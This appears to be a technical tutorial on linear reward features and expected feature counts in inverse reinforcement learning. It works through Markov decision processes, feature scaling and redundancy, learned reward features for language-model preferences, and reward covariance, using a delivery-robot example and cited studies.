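# Linear reward features and expected feature counts for evaluating policies in inverse reinforcement learning

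## Sequential decisions with an unknown reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward function behind the recorded behaviour of a person, animal or machine. A reward function assigns a number to how good each action is in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function. Researchers use it to train robots from human demonstrations, to predict where drivers and pedestrians will go, and to model human and animal preferences.

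Many IRL methods assume that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of a few measurable features, such as the surface under a robot's wheels or the distance to the next car. One can then score a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from its expected feature counts, the average amount of each feature it collects, with later steps counting for less. Comparing policies by these counts takes little computation, even while the weights are uncertain.

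### The Markov decision process

The standard model of decisions that follow one another is the Markov decision process (MDP). In the notation of Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, it has six parts:

- a set of states s, the situations that can occur;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
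- a start distribution p₀, the probability of beginning in each state;
- a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1;
- a reward function r(s, a).

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. The state is therefore a sufficient summary of the past, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) put it in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. Whoever builds the model has to define the state so that this assumption holds. For example, if a robot moves more slowly on a low battery, the state has to include the battery level.

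A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A policy that always picks the same action in the same state is a special case. To run a policy, draw a start state from p₀, draw an action from π, collect the reward, draw the next state from P, and carry on. The return of one such run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Two runs of the same policy may have different returns because actions and transitions can be random. The expected return ρ(π, r), the average over all possible runs, is the usual measure of how good a policy is.

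Discounting expresses impatience. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost as much as present ones. Discounting also keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, no return exceeds R/(1 − γ).

Policy evaluation is the task of computing the expected return of a policy already in hand. One way is to run the policy many times and average. There is also an exact method for anyone who knows the transition probabilities. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s onwards. It equals the reward expected now plus the discounted value of wherever the next step leads:

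V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Each state has one such equation, and all of them are linear in the unknown values, so a computer can solve them together. Averaging V over the start distribution then gives ρ. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the computation for a direct solution on the order of the cube of the number of states. The reward appears in every equation, so each new candidate reward requires a new solution. This is manageable for a single known reward but becomes a problem with thousands of candidates. Feature counts can avoid this repeated work because they depend on the policy and the transitions but not on the reward.

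### A delivery robot with two routes

For example, suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel on a map of six cells. It starts in S, which is paved, and delivers in T. The short route crosses a grass cell, G1, and the long route crosses two paved cells, P1 and P2. A second grass cell, G2, lies on neither route. Each step of a run has exactly one of three features: grass, pavement or delivery.

| Step | Short route | Long route |
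|---|---|---|
| 0 | S (pavement) | S (pavement) |
| 1 | G1 (grass) | P1 (pavement) |
| 2 | T (delivery) | P2 (pavement) |
| 3 | nothing more | T (delivery) |

After the delivery, the robot earns no more reward. Every move succeeds, so the transition probabilities are all 0 or 1, and the start distribution assigns probability 1 to S. The discount factor is 0.9. The robot has a choice of route only in S, so a policy is specified by one number, the probability of choosing the short route.

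The map alone is not enough to determine which route is better. The short route delivers one step sooner, so discounting reduces its delivery reward less. But it crosses grass, and the owner of the lawn may mind. G1 also illustrates the difference between a reward and a value. Entering the cell may give a negative reward, but delivery is the next step, so the expected return from G1 onwards can still be high.

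### When nobody can write the reward down

Removing the reward function leaves the rest of the model intact, so a computer can still simulate both routes and list which cells the robot visits at which step, but it cannot rank the routes. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) write MDP\R for a Markov decision process without its reward function.

Abbeel and Ng's motivating case is highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance from other cars, stays away from the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. These preferences are easy to list, but a reward function also needs weights that set how to trade them off against one another. Although Abbeel and Ng could drive well, they did not believe they could write such a function with confidence. They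 report that engineers often adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Driving instructors teach young adults by demonstrating how to drive rather than by specifying a reward function.

Hand-written rewards also tend to be incomplete. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) sketch a reward for a car on a freeway that another car is trying to join. The reward is +1 for an action that reduces the difference in speed between the two cars near the junction and −1 for an action that increases it. This covers matching speeds but leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, which need further terms and tuning. Such omissions matter because optimisation can exploit a reward function in ways that its designer never wanted, as Gammelli and colleagues warn.

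IRL starts from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … of states and actions. The literature calls whoever produced them the "expert". Arora and Doshi state the problem as finding the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrations, given an MDP without its reward. "Best explains" can be read in different ways. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed the observed behaviour was optimal and looked for rewards under which no other policy does better. Abbeel and Ng made the weaker assumption that the expert tries to maximise the reward but may not succeed.

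On either reading, many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose the owner steers the delivery robot along P1 and P2. Grass may be bad, or pavement may be worth something in itself. Every reward may also be zero, which makes all policies equally good and so fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Because of it, every IRL method needs either a further principle for choosing among the rewards that fit or a way to work with several of them at once.

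A programmer could skip the reward and train a program to copy the expert's actions, which roboticists call behaviour cloning. Gammelli and colleagues compare this with learning a reward for a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A program that has learned to turn right at a particular junction may fail at a junction the expert never reached, whereas a reward that favours fast roads with few stop signs applies throughout the city. Arora and Doshi add that a little more noise in the environment's transitions can make a copied policy useless but leaves the reward unchanged.

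However, that argument depends on the accuracy of the inferred reward. Rawat and Rust show that families of rewards predict identical behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations took place but different behaviour once the transition probabilities change. For example, one can add to the reward the expected discounted change in any function of the state over the next step. This leaves the best policy the same in the original environment but can change it when the transitions differ. A reward that explains the demonstrations perfectly may therefore be wrong for a new environment, unless further assumptions or observations from other environments narrow the choice.

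The approach has nonetheless worked at scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used a model with 360 million parameters to estimate travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. Recommendations based on the model improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Arora and Doshi describe a much smaller application, in which researchers inferred a reward over 24 features from an expert pilot's flights and a remotely controlled helicopter used it to learn advanced manoeuvres.

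### Inferring a reward, finding a policy, judging a policy

Research on IRL involves three tasks that are easy to confuse. The first is inferring a reward function, or a probability distribution over reward functions, from demonstrations. The second is finding a policy that earns as much reward as possible under a given reward function. The third is judging how good a given policy is, regardless of where it came from. When the reward is known, this third task is policy evaluation.

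Success at one of these jobs does not guarantee success at another. Doubling every reward in an MDP and adding five changes the rewards but not the best policy. Conversely, two reward functions that differ at only a few state-action pairs can lead to very different behaviour. Arora and Doshi therefore advise against judging an inferred reward by its numerical distance from the true one. Counting the states where the learned policy departs from the expert's is not much better, since one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the whole task. They recommend comparing the two policies' returns under the true reward.

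This evaluation requires knowing the true reward, which is normally possible only in experiments where the researchers wrote it themselves. In other cases, one can judge a policy only against plausible rewards. Suppose a manufacturer supplies a delivery robot that always takes the short route. To judge it, the buyer only needs to ask how the short route performs under each reward that the demonstrations do not rule out, and how likely each of those rewards is. The buyer does not need to design a better robot or settle on a single reward function.

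Evaluating a policy can also be much easier than finding the best one. A cautious buyer might score a policy by its value at risk, here a low quantile of its expected return over the plausible rewards. Brown and colleagues point out that methods exist for scoring a given policy this way, but that finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Finding a good policy does not always require recovering the right reward, since Abbeel and Ng's algorithm comes close to the expert's performance without a guarantee of recovering the expert's reward.

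### Where the linear form came from

The idea of inferring rewards from behaviour is older in economics, where Rawat and Rust trace a parallel literature on dynamic discrete choice. In machine learning, Russell posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and Ng and Russell followed two years later with three algorithms. The simplest keeps a table with a separate reward for each state, which is feasible when there are few enough states to list. The linear form entered IRL with another, which handles state spaces that may be infinite by approximating the reward as a linear combination of fixed functions of the state, so that only a few coefficients are unknown. The remaining algorithm works from a finite set of recorded trajectories instead of the complete policy.

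Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of features that the learner knows in advance. Their driving simulation used 15 features, five for the car's position in one of three lanes or off the road on either side, and ten for the distance to the closest car in the same lane. They called the expected discounted sums of the features under a policy "feature expectations". Arora and Doshi call the same quantity "expected feature count", and Brown and colleagues call it "expected discounted feature counts", or feature counts for short.

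Later methods often represent the reward with a neural network, a development that *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) traces from early work on feature matching. The linear form is still used. For example, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) defines the IRL problem for a linear reward as finding weights whose best policy has the same feature counts as the expert. For the delivery robot, a linear reward has three unknown weights, one each for grass, pavement and delivery. A table of rewards would need a number for every cell, including G2, which no demonstration along either route enters.

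## Writing the reward as features times weights

The linear model starts from a feature map φ, which gives each state-action pair a list of k numbers. Each number measures one property of taking that action in that state. To get the reward, multiply each number by its weight and add up the products:

r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) = w₁ φ₁(s, a) + w₂ φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖ φₖ(s, a)

The features are known, and the same k weights apply to every state-action pair. If we stack the pairs' feature lists as the rows of a matrix Φ, we can write all the rewards as r = Φw. Here r is a column vector with one entry per pair, w is the column vector of weights, and Φ has one column per feature.

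In the delivery example, the robot has two actions in S and one in every other cell, so there are seven state-action pairs. Suppose the owner's weights for grass, pavement and delivery are w = (−3, −1, 10). The middle three columns below are Φ, and the last column is r.

| State and action | Grass | Pavement | Delivery | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, take the short route | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| S, take the long route | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
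| G1, move on | 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| P1, move on | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| P2, move on | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| G2, move on | 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| T, hand over the parcel | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

After the delivery, the robot enters an end state that is not in the table and whose features are all zero. G1 and G2 have identical rows, so they have the same reward whatever the weights are, and anything learned about the reward of one applies to the other. The two actions in S also have identical rows because these features depend only on the robot's current cell.

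### Linear in the weights

The reward is linear in the weights, but a feature can be any function of the state. Suppose the owner minds the robot crossing wet grass much more than dry grass, but doesn't mind it crossing wet pavement. No weighted sum of "grass" and "wetness" can express this, because a penalty on wetness would also apply to pavement. A feature that equals 1 on wet grass and 0 everywhere else can express it, provided the state includes the weather. With this feature added, the reward is still a weighted sum, with one more weight to learn.

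A computer program can also be a weighted sum of features, even if it doesn't look like one. In *GRACE* (2025), a language model writes reward functions as code. Its reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, adds up terms such as 2 × min(0, x) and −2 × max(0, x), where x is one of the robot's state readings. Each term is a fixed nonlinear function multiplied by a constant, so the whole program has the form w · φ. The code still needs checking, even though it is readable. For example, a comment beside the first term describes a bonus for negative readings, but min(0, x) is negative when x is negative, so the term lowers the reward.

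### What a fixed set of features leaves out

Features can be chosen so that they place no restriction on the reward. If Φ is the identity matrix, each row has its 1 in a different column, so every state-action pair has its own weight, as Brown and colleagues note. Each weight is then the reward for its pair. The delivery robot has seven weights in this case instead of three.

Sharing features between states reduces the number of reward parameters more as the problem gets larger. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. A table would have needed 16,384 rewards, one for each cell, while their reward had 64 weights.

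Writing the reward as Φw rules out every reward outside the span of Φ, the set of all rewards that Φw can produce as w varies. In the delivery example, the span is a three-dimensional subspace of a seven-dimensional space, and it contains no reward that treats G1 and G2 differently. If the owner has just reseeded G1 and would rather the robot used G2, no choice of weights can express that preference, and more demonstrations will not help.

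Even so, papers often introduce the linear form as if it didn't limit which rewards can be represented. Brown and colleagues assume it "without loss of generality" and add that the features can be arbitrarily complex. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call the linear form "not restrictive" because they assume nothing about φ. They point out that if one of the features is the reward itself, a weight of 1 on that feature recovers the reward exactly.

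That argument is correct, but it is of little use in IRL, where the reward is unknown. Features chosen in advance can represent every possible reward only if Φ has as many linearly independent columns as there are state-action pairs. Such a Φ is equivalent to the identity matrix and leaves as many weights to learn as there are state-action pairs. Assuming a linear reward therefore loses generality only when the features are fixed. Both situations occur in the same paper. To transfer skills between tasks, Barreto and colleagues fix φ and consider only the tasks that some w can describe, such as those of an animal that values food and water differently as it becomes hungry or thirsty.

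Their method uses successor features, which are feature counts computed separately for each starting state or state-action pair. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) lists as a shortcoming that this approach is limited to the span of features designed in advance.

When a known reward lies outside the span, one can still use the closest reward inside it. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, gives the standard projection:

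w = (E[φ φᵀ])⁻¹ E[r φ]

The averages run over the state-action pairs in a data set, and the resulting weights minimise the average squared error on those data. If the features are 0 or 1 and never overlap, as in the delivery example, each weight is the average reward of the pairs that have the feature. Suppose the true rewards are −5 in G1 and −1 in G2. Data that cover both cells equally give grass a weight of −3, which is wrong by 2 in each. Data from the short route alone give −5, which is exact in G1 and wrong by 4 in G2. The best linear approximation therefore depends on where the data come from as well as on the features.

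How much this matters varies between experiments. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) compares ordinary successor features with a variant that does not need a linear reward, using reward functions that a linear fit approximates with varying accuracy. The two methods performed about equally when the linear fit had a mean error of 0.125, but the linear method collected less than half the variant's return when the mean error was 1.625.

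By contrast, Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, removed the linear restriction from a related method and gained little. They let the finer features depend on a first, coarse description of the task. Performance at reaching goals with a simulated robot arm improved by a relative 15%, and gains elsewhere were moderate. The larger gains were mainly on tasks that needed spatial precision, where projecting onto a few broad features blurs the location of the reward. They concluded that expressiveness was not a key limit in the environments they tested. The two studies' results are compatible if most of these tasks had rewards close to the span. In both studies the algorithm had access to the reward while fitting the weights. In IRL the reward is unknown, so nobody can measure its distance from the span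 directly, and missing features are harder to detect.

### What to measure, and in what units

Features can describe states, state-action pairs or whole transitions. Abbeel and Ng use features of states and remark that state-action features cause no extra difficulty. The delivery robot would need them if one of the turns out of S used more battery. Barreto and colleagues let features depend on the next state too, φ(s, a, s′), which suits events such as a skid or a collision. To return to the form φ(s, a), average over the possible next states:

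φ(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) φ(s, a, s′)

The averaged features depend on the transition probabilities, so one has to recompute them if better tyres change how the robot moves. Features can also include how a very large population of agents is distributed over the states, as in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026). The reward there is still a weighted sum of the features.

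A binary feature adds its weight to the reward when it is present, whereas a continuous feature changes the reward in proportion to its value. If speed is a feature with a positive weight, then faster is always better, and going from 100 to 110 km/h is worth as much as going from 30 to 40. Representing a preference for moderate speed requires a different feature, such as the squared distance from a target speed, or several binary features for ranges of speed. Abbeel and Ng used the second approach for the distance to the nearest car, which they divided into ten features. This can represent almost any preference about distance but requires ten weights.

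Changing a feature's units leaves every reward the same if its weight is rescaled to match. For example, if each grass cell is 100 centimetres wide and the feature records centimetres of grass, its value rises from 1 to 100 and the weight changes from −3 to −0.03. But many methods limit the size of w, so the choice of units can affect which rewards are possible. Abbeel and Ng keep each feature between 0 and 1 and require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, so that no reward exceeds 1 in size. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) keeps every feature and every weight between −1 and 1, which allows rewards as large as the number of features.

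Neither limit rules out any ranking of policies, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. The absolute values of the owner's weights sum to 14, so dividing each weight by 14 satisfies Abbeel and Ng's condition without changing the best route. But the limit does affect which rewards seem typical. Under the same limit, one grass cell can subtract at most 1 from the reward if the feature counts cells and at most 100 if it counts centimetres, while delivery can add at most 1 either way. Someone who starts by treating all permitted weights as equally likely will therefore expect grass to dominate in the second case, only because of the unit.

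Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, used this to object to Abbeel and Ng's method, which looks for a policy with feature counts close to the expert's. Close counts guarantee a similar return only if the features are scaled correctly. Suppose two features each have weight 1, the expert's counts are 0 and 1, and another policy's counts are −0.01 and 1. The other policy's return is 1% lower than the expert's. But if the first feature's scale is wrong and it should count 200 times as much, the same gap in counts makes the policy's return −1, while the expert's is still 1.

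They also tested the effect on a 10 by 10 grid with five features. When they mixed the features with a random invertible matrix, which leaves the span unchanged, the average error of one of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms rose from 0.047 to 0.070. This rise is weak evidence, because errors with the original features varied widely between runs. The error of their own method, which adjusts the reward so that the resulting policy imitates the expert's actions, fell from 0.005 to 0. Adding noise to the features, which moves the true reward out of the span, raised the errors more, to 0.247 for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and 0.016 for the other method.

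The scale of the features also affects how quickly a learner's estimate of the weights changes. In *MORAL* (2022), each feature is a reward function learned from demonstrations, and people's answers to comparison questions determine the weights. If one feature takes very large values, a single answer can rule out much of the range of plausible weights. *MORAL* therefore divides each feature by the size of the return that its own expert policy earns, so that their scales are comparable.

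Redundant features cause a different problem. Suppose someone adds a fourth feature to the delivery example, equal to 1 on every step until the parcel is delivered. This feature is the sum of the other three, so adding 5 to its weight and subtracting 5 from each of the others leaves every reward unchanged. No data can therefore determine the four weights separately, and the individual weights lose their meaning. The Hopper reward from *GRACE* contains an example. For one reading, x, it adds 2 × min(0, x) and subtracts 0.5 × max(0, −x). These are the same feature with opposite signs, so the total is 2.5 × min(0, x).

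Duplicate features can also change the inferred reward. If the weights have independent priors with the same variance, entering grass twice doubles the prior variance of grass's total effect. Checking the rank of Φ, its number of linearly independent columns, reveals exact duplicates, but near-duplicates are more common and require judgement.

### Features made by hand

In most early work, researchers wrote the features by hand. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) lists three difficulties with this: the features have to represent what a user cares about, be expressive enough to tell one user from another, and have the right functional form. For example, features that capture ordinary good driving may be too coarse to distinguish two drivers' styles.

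A cautious designer may include every feature that could matter. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) uses 30 hand-made features and three artificial judges whose preferences depend on only some of them. The features can represent each judge's reward, but the learner has to find out which ones to ignore. A longer list is less likely to leave out something important, but it requires more data.

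One can also derive features from the demonstrations. In 2017, Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli used the fact that small changes to an optimal policy bring no first-order gain in return. They generated basis functions that span the rewards for which this holds at the expert's policy, then searched within that span. This removes the need to guess the features, but the result describes what one expert did, and the functions may not mean anything to a person.

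### From stated objectives to weights

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, turn a task described in ordinary language into a linear reward in three ordered steps. They start from what the designer wants and work towards features.

The designer first lists the objectives of the task and asks why each one matters. For a car journey, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both serve the more fundamental objective of minimising time, while "avoid tolls" serves the objective of minimising cost. The designer then finds at least one measurable outcome variable for each fundamental objective, such as trip duration in seconds or peak acceleration. If an agent could game a variable, Shi and Knox recommend using several different ones, so that gaming all of them at once requires behaviour close to what the designer wanted.

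This usually yields more variables than the reward needs. In the second step, the designer draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it affects, and gives each variable a cost, such as the cost of measuring it. A variable is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The task is to cover every variable that matters at the lowest total cost.

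Suppose the delivery robot's owner cares about damage to the lawn, which depends on how often the robot crosses the grass and how wet the soil is. Inspecting the lawn costs 5, counting crossings costs 1, and measuring wetness costs 2. Selecting crossings and wetness as features accounts for the damage at a total cost of 3, instead of 5 for inspection.

Shi and Knox prove that finding a minimum-cost cover is equivalent to cutting every path from the graph's starting points to the variables that matter, which standard maximum-flow algorithms can do in polynomial time. However, a cover does not guarantee that the objective is a weighted sum of the features. If the damage depends on crossings multiplied by wetness, the two selected variables determine it, but no weighted sum of them equals it, so the designer would have to add the product as a feature.

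The third step fits the weights by asking someone to compare pairs of hypothetical outcomes. Only the direction of w matters, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the preferences unchanged. Each answer removes part of the remaining region of possible weights. For example, the owner might choose between one extra grass cell and two extra paved cells. An owner with the weights above prefers the paved cells, since −2 is better than −3, and this answer rules out every w in which the grass weight is more than twice the pavement weight. The algorithm then computes a centre of the remaining region and constructs the next pair so that either answer removes a large part of it.

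With n features, this takes O(n log κ) queries, where κ = nR/ε, R is the size of the initial region and ε is the error the designer will accept. Because ε is inside the logarithm, halving it adds a number of queries roughly proportional to n. The bound omits a constant factor, so it does not give the actual number of queries for three features.

The guarantee also assumes that every answer is right. The method keeps only weights that agree with all the answers, so one mistake can permanently remove the true weights. Probabilistic methods avoid this by making the contradicted weights less likely instead of impossible. The algorithm also invents the outcomes it asks about, and some may be hard to imagine. Shi and Knox suggest rounding the numbers or moving the outcomes closer to familiar ones. They prove their results about the graph but run no experiments, so it is unknown how well people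 carry out the first step or how reliably they answer.

### A linear last layer on learned features

A neural network can learn the features from data. A typical reward network transforms its input through many layers into a list of numbers, and its last layer multiplies these by weights and adds them up. If we train the network and then freeze every layer except the last, the frozen layers compute a fixed feature map φ. The reward is again w · φ, where w holds the last layer's weights.

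Freezing the features φ makes the weights w much easier to fit. Suppose the data consist of comparisons between two responses, y and y′, to the same prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a common choice, gives the probability that a person prefers y as σ(w · [φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)]), where the logistic function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. With φ fixed, fitting w is logistic regression, a convex problem in which every local optimum is also global. Bayesian REX, which infers a distribution over the weights, also relies on pretrained features for its speed.

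*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) used this form to adapt language-model rewards to individual people. An ordinary reward model uses the same weights for everyone, so if 51% of users prefer one answer, it can leave the other 49% dissatisfied every time. The paper's reward-feature model learns a shared φ from many raters and separate weights for each rater. For a new user, it freezes φ and fits only that user's weights.

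The experiment used a model built on Gemma, a language model with two billion parameters, and artificial users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs. The model was not given these properties and had to learn its own features. After ten comparisons from a new user, it predicted that user's other preferences correctly about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two general-purpose models from 2024, performed at chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompts.

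For comparison, the researchers also took an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between raters, and refitted its last layer for each new user. This did no better than leaving the model unchanged. A linear last layer can only recombine the features that the earlier layers compute, and features good enough to predict the average preference apparently do not span the ways in which people differ.

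The artificial users suited the method because their preferences were weighted sums. In a harder test, existing reward models trained on human judgements replaced the artificial users, and the reward-feature model matched or beat ordinary reward models in most cases. Barreto and colleagues also show theoretically that adding raters can remove all of the error, while collecting more comparisons from the same raters cannot. For a fixed total number of comparisons, their error bound is lower when many raters make a few comparisons each.

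Whether to freeze the features depends on how good they are. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) compares frozen features, trained to reflect how context changes a person's preferences, with features from networks trained on several rewards at once. With only five or ten queries about a new reward, the frozen features correctly predicted up to 14.9% more answers (in relative terms) than the best alternative. Freezing the alternative networks made little difference with so few queries.

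Learning the features makes the weights even harder to interpret. If φ and w are both unknown, multiplying the features by any invertible matrix and the weights by its inverse leaves every reward unchanged, so a single learned weight has no interpretation until something else fixes the features. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recovers both from behaviour in a simulated task, but the recovered weights can be compared with the true ones only after a change of basis and a correction for shifts and scale.

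Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, tried to make a reward model interpretable with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal activity using a few features from a very large set. They trained it on activity halfway up a Llama-3 model, discarded the layers above, and added a linear last layer that computes a reward from the features. The eight-billion-parameter version has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active for any response. GPT-4o then described the features based on the texts that activated them. For example, one feature responds to calculations and programming and has a small positive weight.

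The autoencoder stays frozen while the reward model trains, but the language-model layers below it keep changing. The features can therefore drift from what the autoencoder first learned, which is a reason to describe them after training, as Zhang and colleagues did. After training, φ is fixed, and a designer can edit the reward by hand. Changing one weight cannot affect the reward for any response in which that feature is inactive. When the researchers changed the weights of some safety-related features, the rewards shifted substantially on the targeted texts and hardly at all on the others.

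## How shared features make rewards correlated

In a linear reward, each weight contributes to the reward of every state that has its feature. Evidence about one state's reward is therefore evidence about the reward of every other state that shares a feature with it. The two grass cells in the delivery example, G1 and G2, have the same features, so they always have the same reward.

Most pairs of states share some features and differ in others. Brown and colleagues describe the rewards of such states as correlated through the features in Φ. One can calculate how strongly they are correlated by treating the unknown weights as random variables.

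### The covariance rule

Suppose w has mean m and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each weight, which measures how uncertain it is, and the other entries record how pairs of weights vary together. Since r = Φw, the rewards have mean Φm and differ from it by Φ(w − m). Their covariance matrix is therefore

Cov(r) = E[Φ(w − m)(w − m)ᵀΦᵀ] = ΦΣΦᵀ

The last step takes Φ outside the average because Φ is fixed. For two state-action pairs with feature lists φᵢ and φⱼ, the covariance of the rewards is φᵢᵀΣφⱼ. This rule holds for any distribution over the weights with finite variances, normal or not, before or after observing the demonstrations.

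If the weights are independent and each has variance 1, then Σ is the identity matrix and the covariance of two rewards is the dot product of their feature lists. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses a prior of this kind, a normal distribution with mean 0. Under this prior, the rewards of a grass cell and a paved cell are uncorrelated because the cells have no features in common.

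Rewards can also be correlated without a shared feature if the feature weights are correlated. Suppose the robot could cross a flower bed, and people who mind tracks on their lawn usually mind tracks in their flower beds. A designer could give the two weights a variance of 1 each and a covariance of 0.8. The rewards of grass cells and flower-bed cells would then have a correlation of 0.8.

### A dry cell and a wet cell

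Take a second lawn with one dry and one wet grass cell. The first feature equals 1 on any grass, and the second equals 1 only on wet grass. The dry cell has features (1, 0) and reward w₁, while the wet cell has features (1, 1) and reward w₁ + w₂. Suppose both weights are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The rule gives these variances and covariances:

| | Dry cell | Wet cell |
|---|---|---|
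| Dry cell | 1 | 1 |
| Wet cell | 1 | 2 |

The correlation is 1/√(1 × 2) = 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Suppose we learn that the dry cell's reward is −1. Then w₁ = −1, and the wet cell's reward is −1 + w₂. Its expected value falls from 0 to −1 and its variance from 2 to 1. The remaining uncertainty is entirely about the effect of wetness.

Learning the wet cell's reward instead gives less information about w₁, because it reveals only the sum of the two weights. If that reward is −1, the dry cell's expected reward becomes −0.5 and its variance falls from 1 to 0.5. Learning either cell's reward halves the variance of the other's, because the squared correlation, here 1/2, is the share of one reward's variance that the other explains.

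In practice, nobody observes these rewards. A demonstration shows only the expert's actions, which depend on the rewards along whole routes and on how reliably the expert chooses. One therefore infers a posterior distribution over the weights from these actions, which usually leaves more uncertainty than observing the rewards would. The covariance rule still applies, with the posterior covariance of the weights in place of Σ.

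### Rewards, trajectories and weights

Correlated rewards are easy to confuse with features that occur together along trajectories. Both routes in the delivery example start on pavement and end with a delivery, so every demonstration of either route contains both features. But if the weights are independent, we can't infer anything about the reward for delivery from the reward for pavement. How often features occur together depends on the map and the policy, while the correlation between rewards depends on Φ and the distribution of w.

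The other correlation is between the weights in the posterior, and features that occur together can cause it. Suppose every demonstration on the second lawn crosses only wet grass. The two features then always appear together, so the data contain information only about w₁ + w₂. If the data fixed this sum at −1, any increase in one weight would require an equal decrease in the other, so the weights would have a correlation of −1 even if they were independent in the prior. The wet cell's reward would be known exactly, while each weight would remain uncertain.

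The weights of features in different cells can also become correlated in the posterior. If the delivery robot's owner steers it along the long route, grass is probably worse than pavement. The lower the weight of pavement, the lower the weight of grass has to be to explain the detour, so the two weights become positively correlated. By the covariance rule, the rewards of G1 and P1 also become positively correlated, although they share no feature and were uncorrelated under the prior.

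Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) model a related effect in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They infer the expected return from taking each action and acting optimally afterwards, and they explicitly represent the covariances between these returns. Returns are linked along trajectories because each one includes the discounted value of the next state. They are also linked within a state, because adding the same constant to the returns of all its actions leaves the expert's choice probabilities unchanged. The data can therefore determine the differences between those returns more precisely than their overall level.

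In *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues study rewards that are correlated across a population, so that how much a person likes one item helps predict how much they like another. Their covariance matrix describes differences between people, whereas Σ here describes uncertainty about one owner. They prove that knowing what share of people prefer each item in every pair is not enough to determine their matrix. For example, if all items have the same average value, every comparison splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are. Asking people to pick the best of three items does determine the matrix, up to shifts and scale that don't affect choices.

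### States the expert never visited

An experiment by Bajgar and colleagues illustrates how little a few demonstrations reveal when states share no features. They generated 100 grids of 8 by 8 cells and gave each cell its own normally distributed reward. Five demonstrations of five steps each could cover at most 25 of the 64 cells, and the rewards of many unvisited cells remained very uncertain.

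The policy that was optimal under the true reward did nothing to avoid those cells. It averaged only 64 over the rewards in the posterior, on a scale where 0 is a random policy's return under the true reward and 100 is its own. Over the worst tenth of those rewards it averaged −4, while a policy chosen to do well in that tenth averaged 62. Some of the remaining uncertainty could have been avoided if the cells had belonged to a few known types of terrain, because a visit to one cell would then have given information about others.

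Abbeel and Ng's 128 by 128 grid is at the other extreme, with one weight for each region of 256 cells. Each of the 64 weights was zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The researchers then rescaled the weights to sum to 1. A typical grid thus had rewards in six or seven regions. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of attempts failed and moved it randomly. The demonstrations came from an optimal expert.

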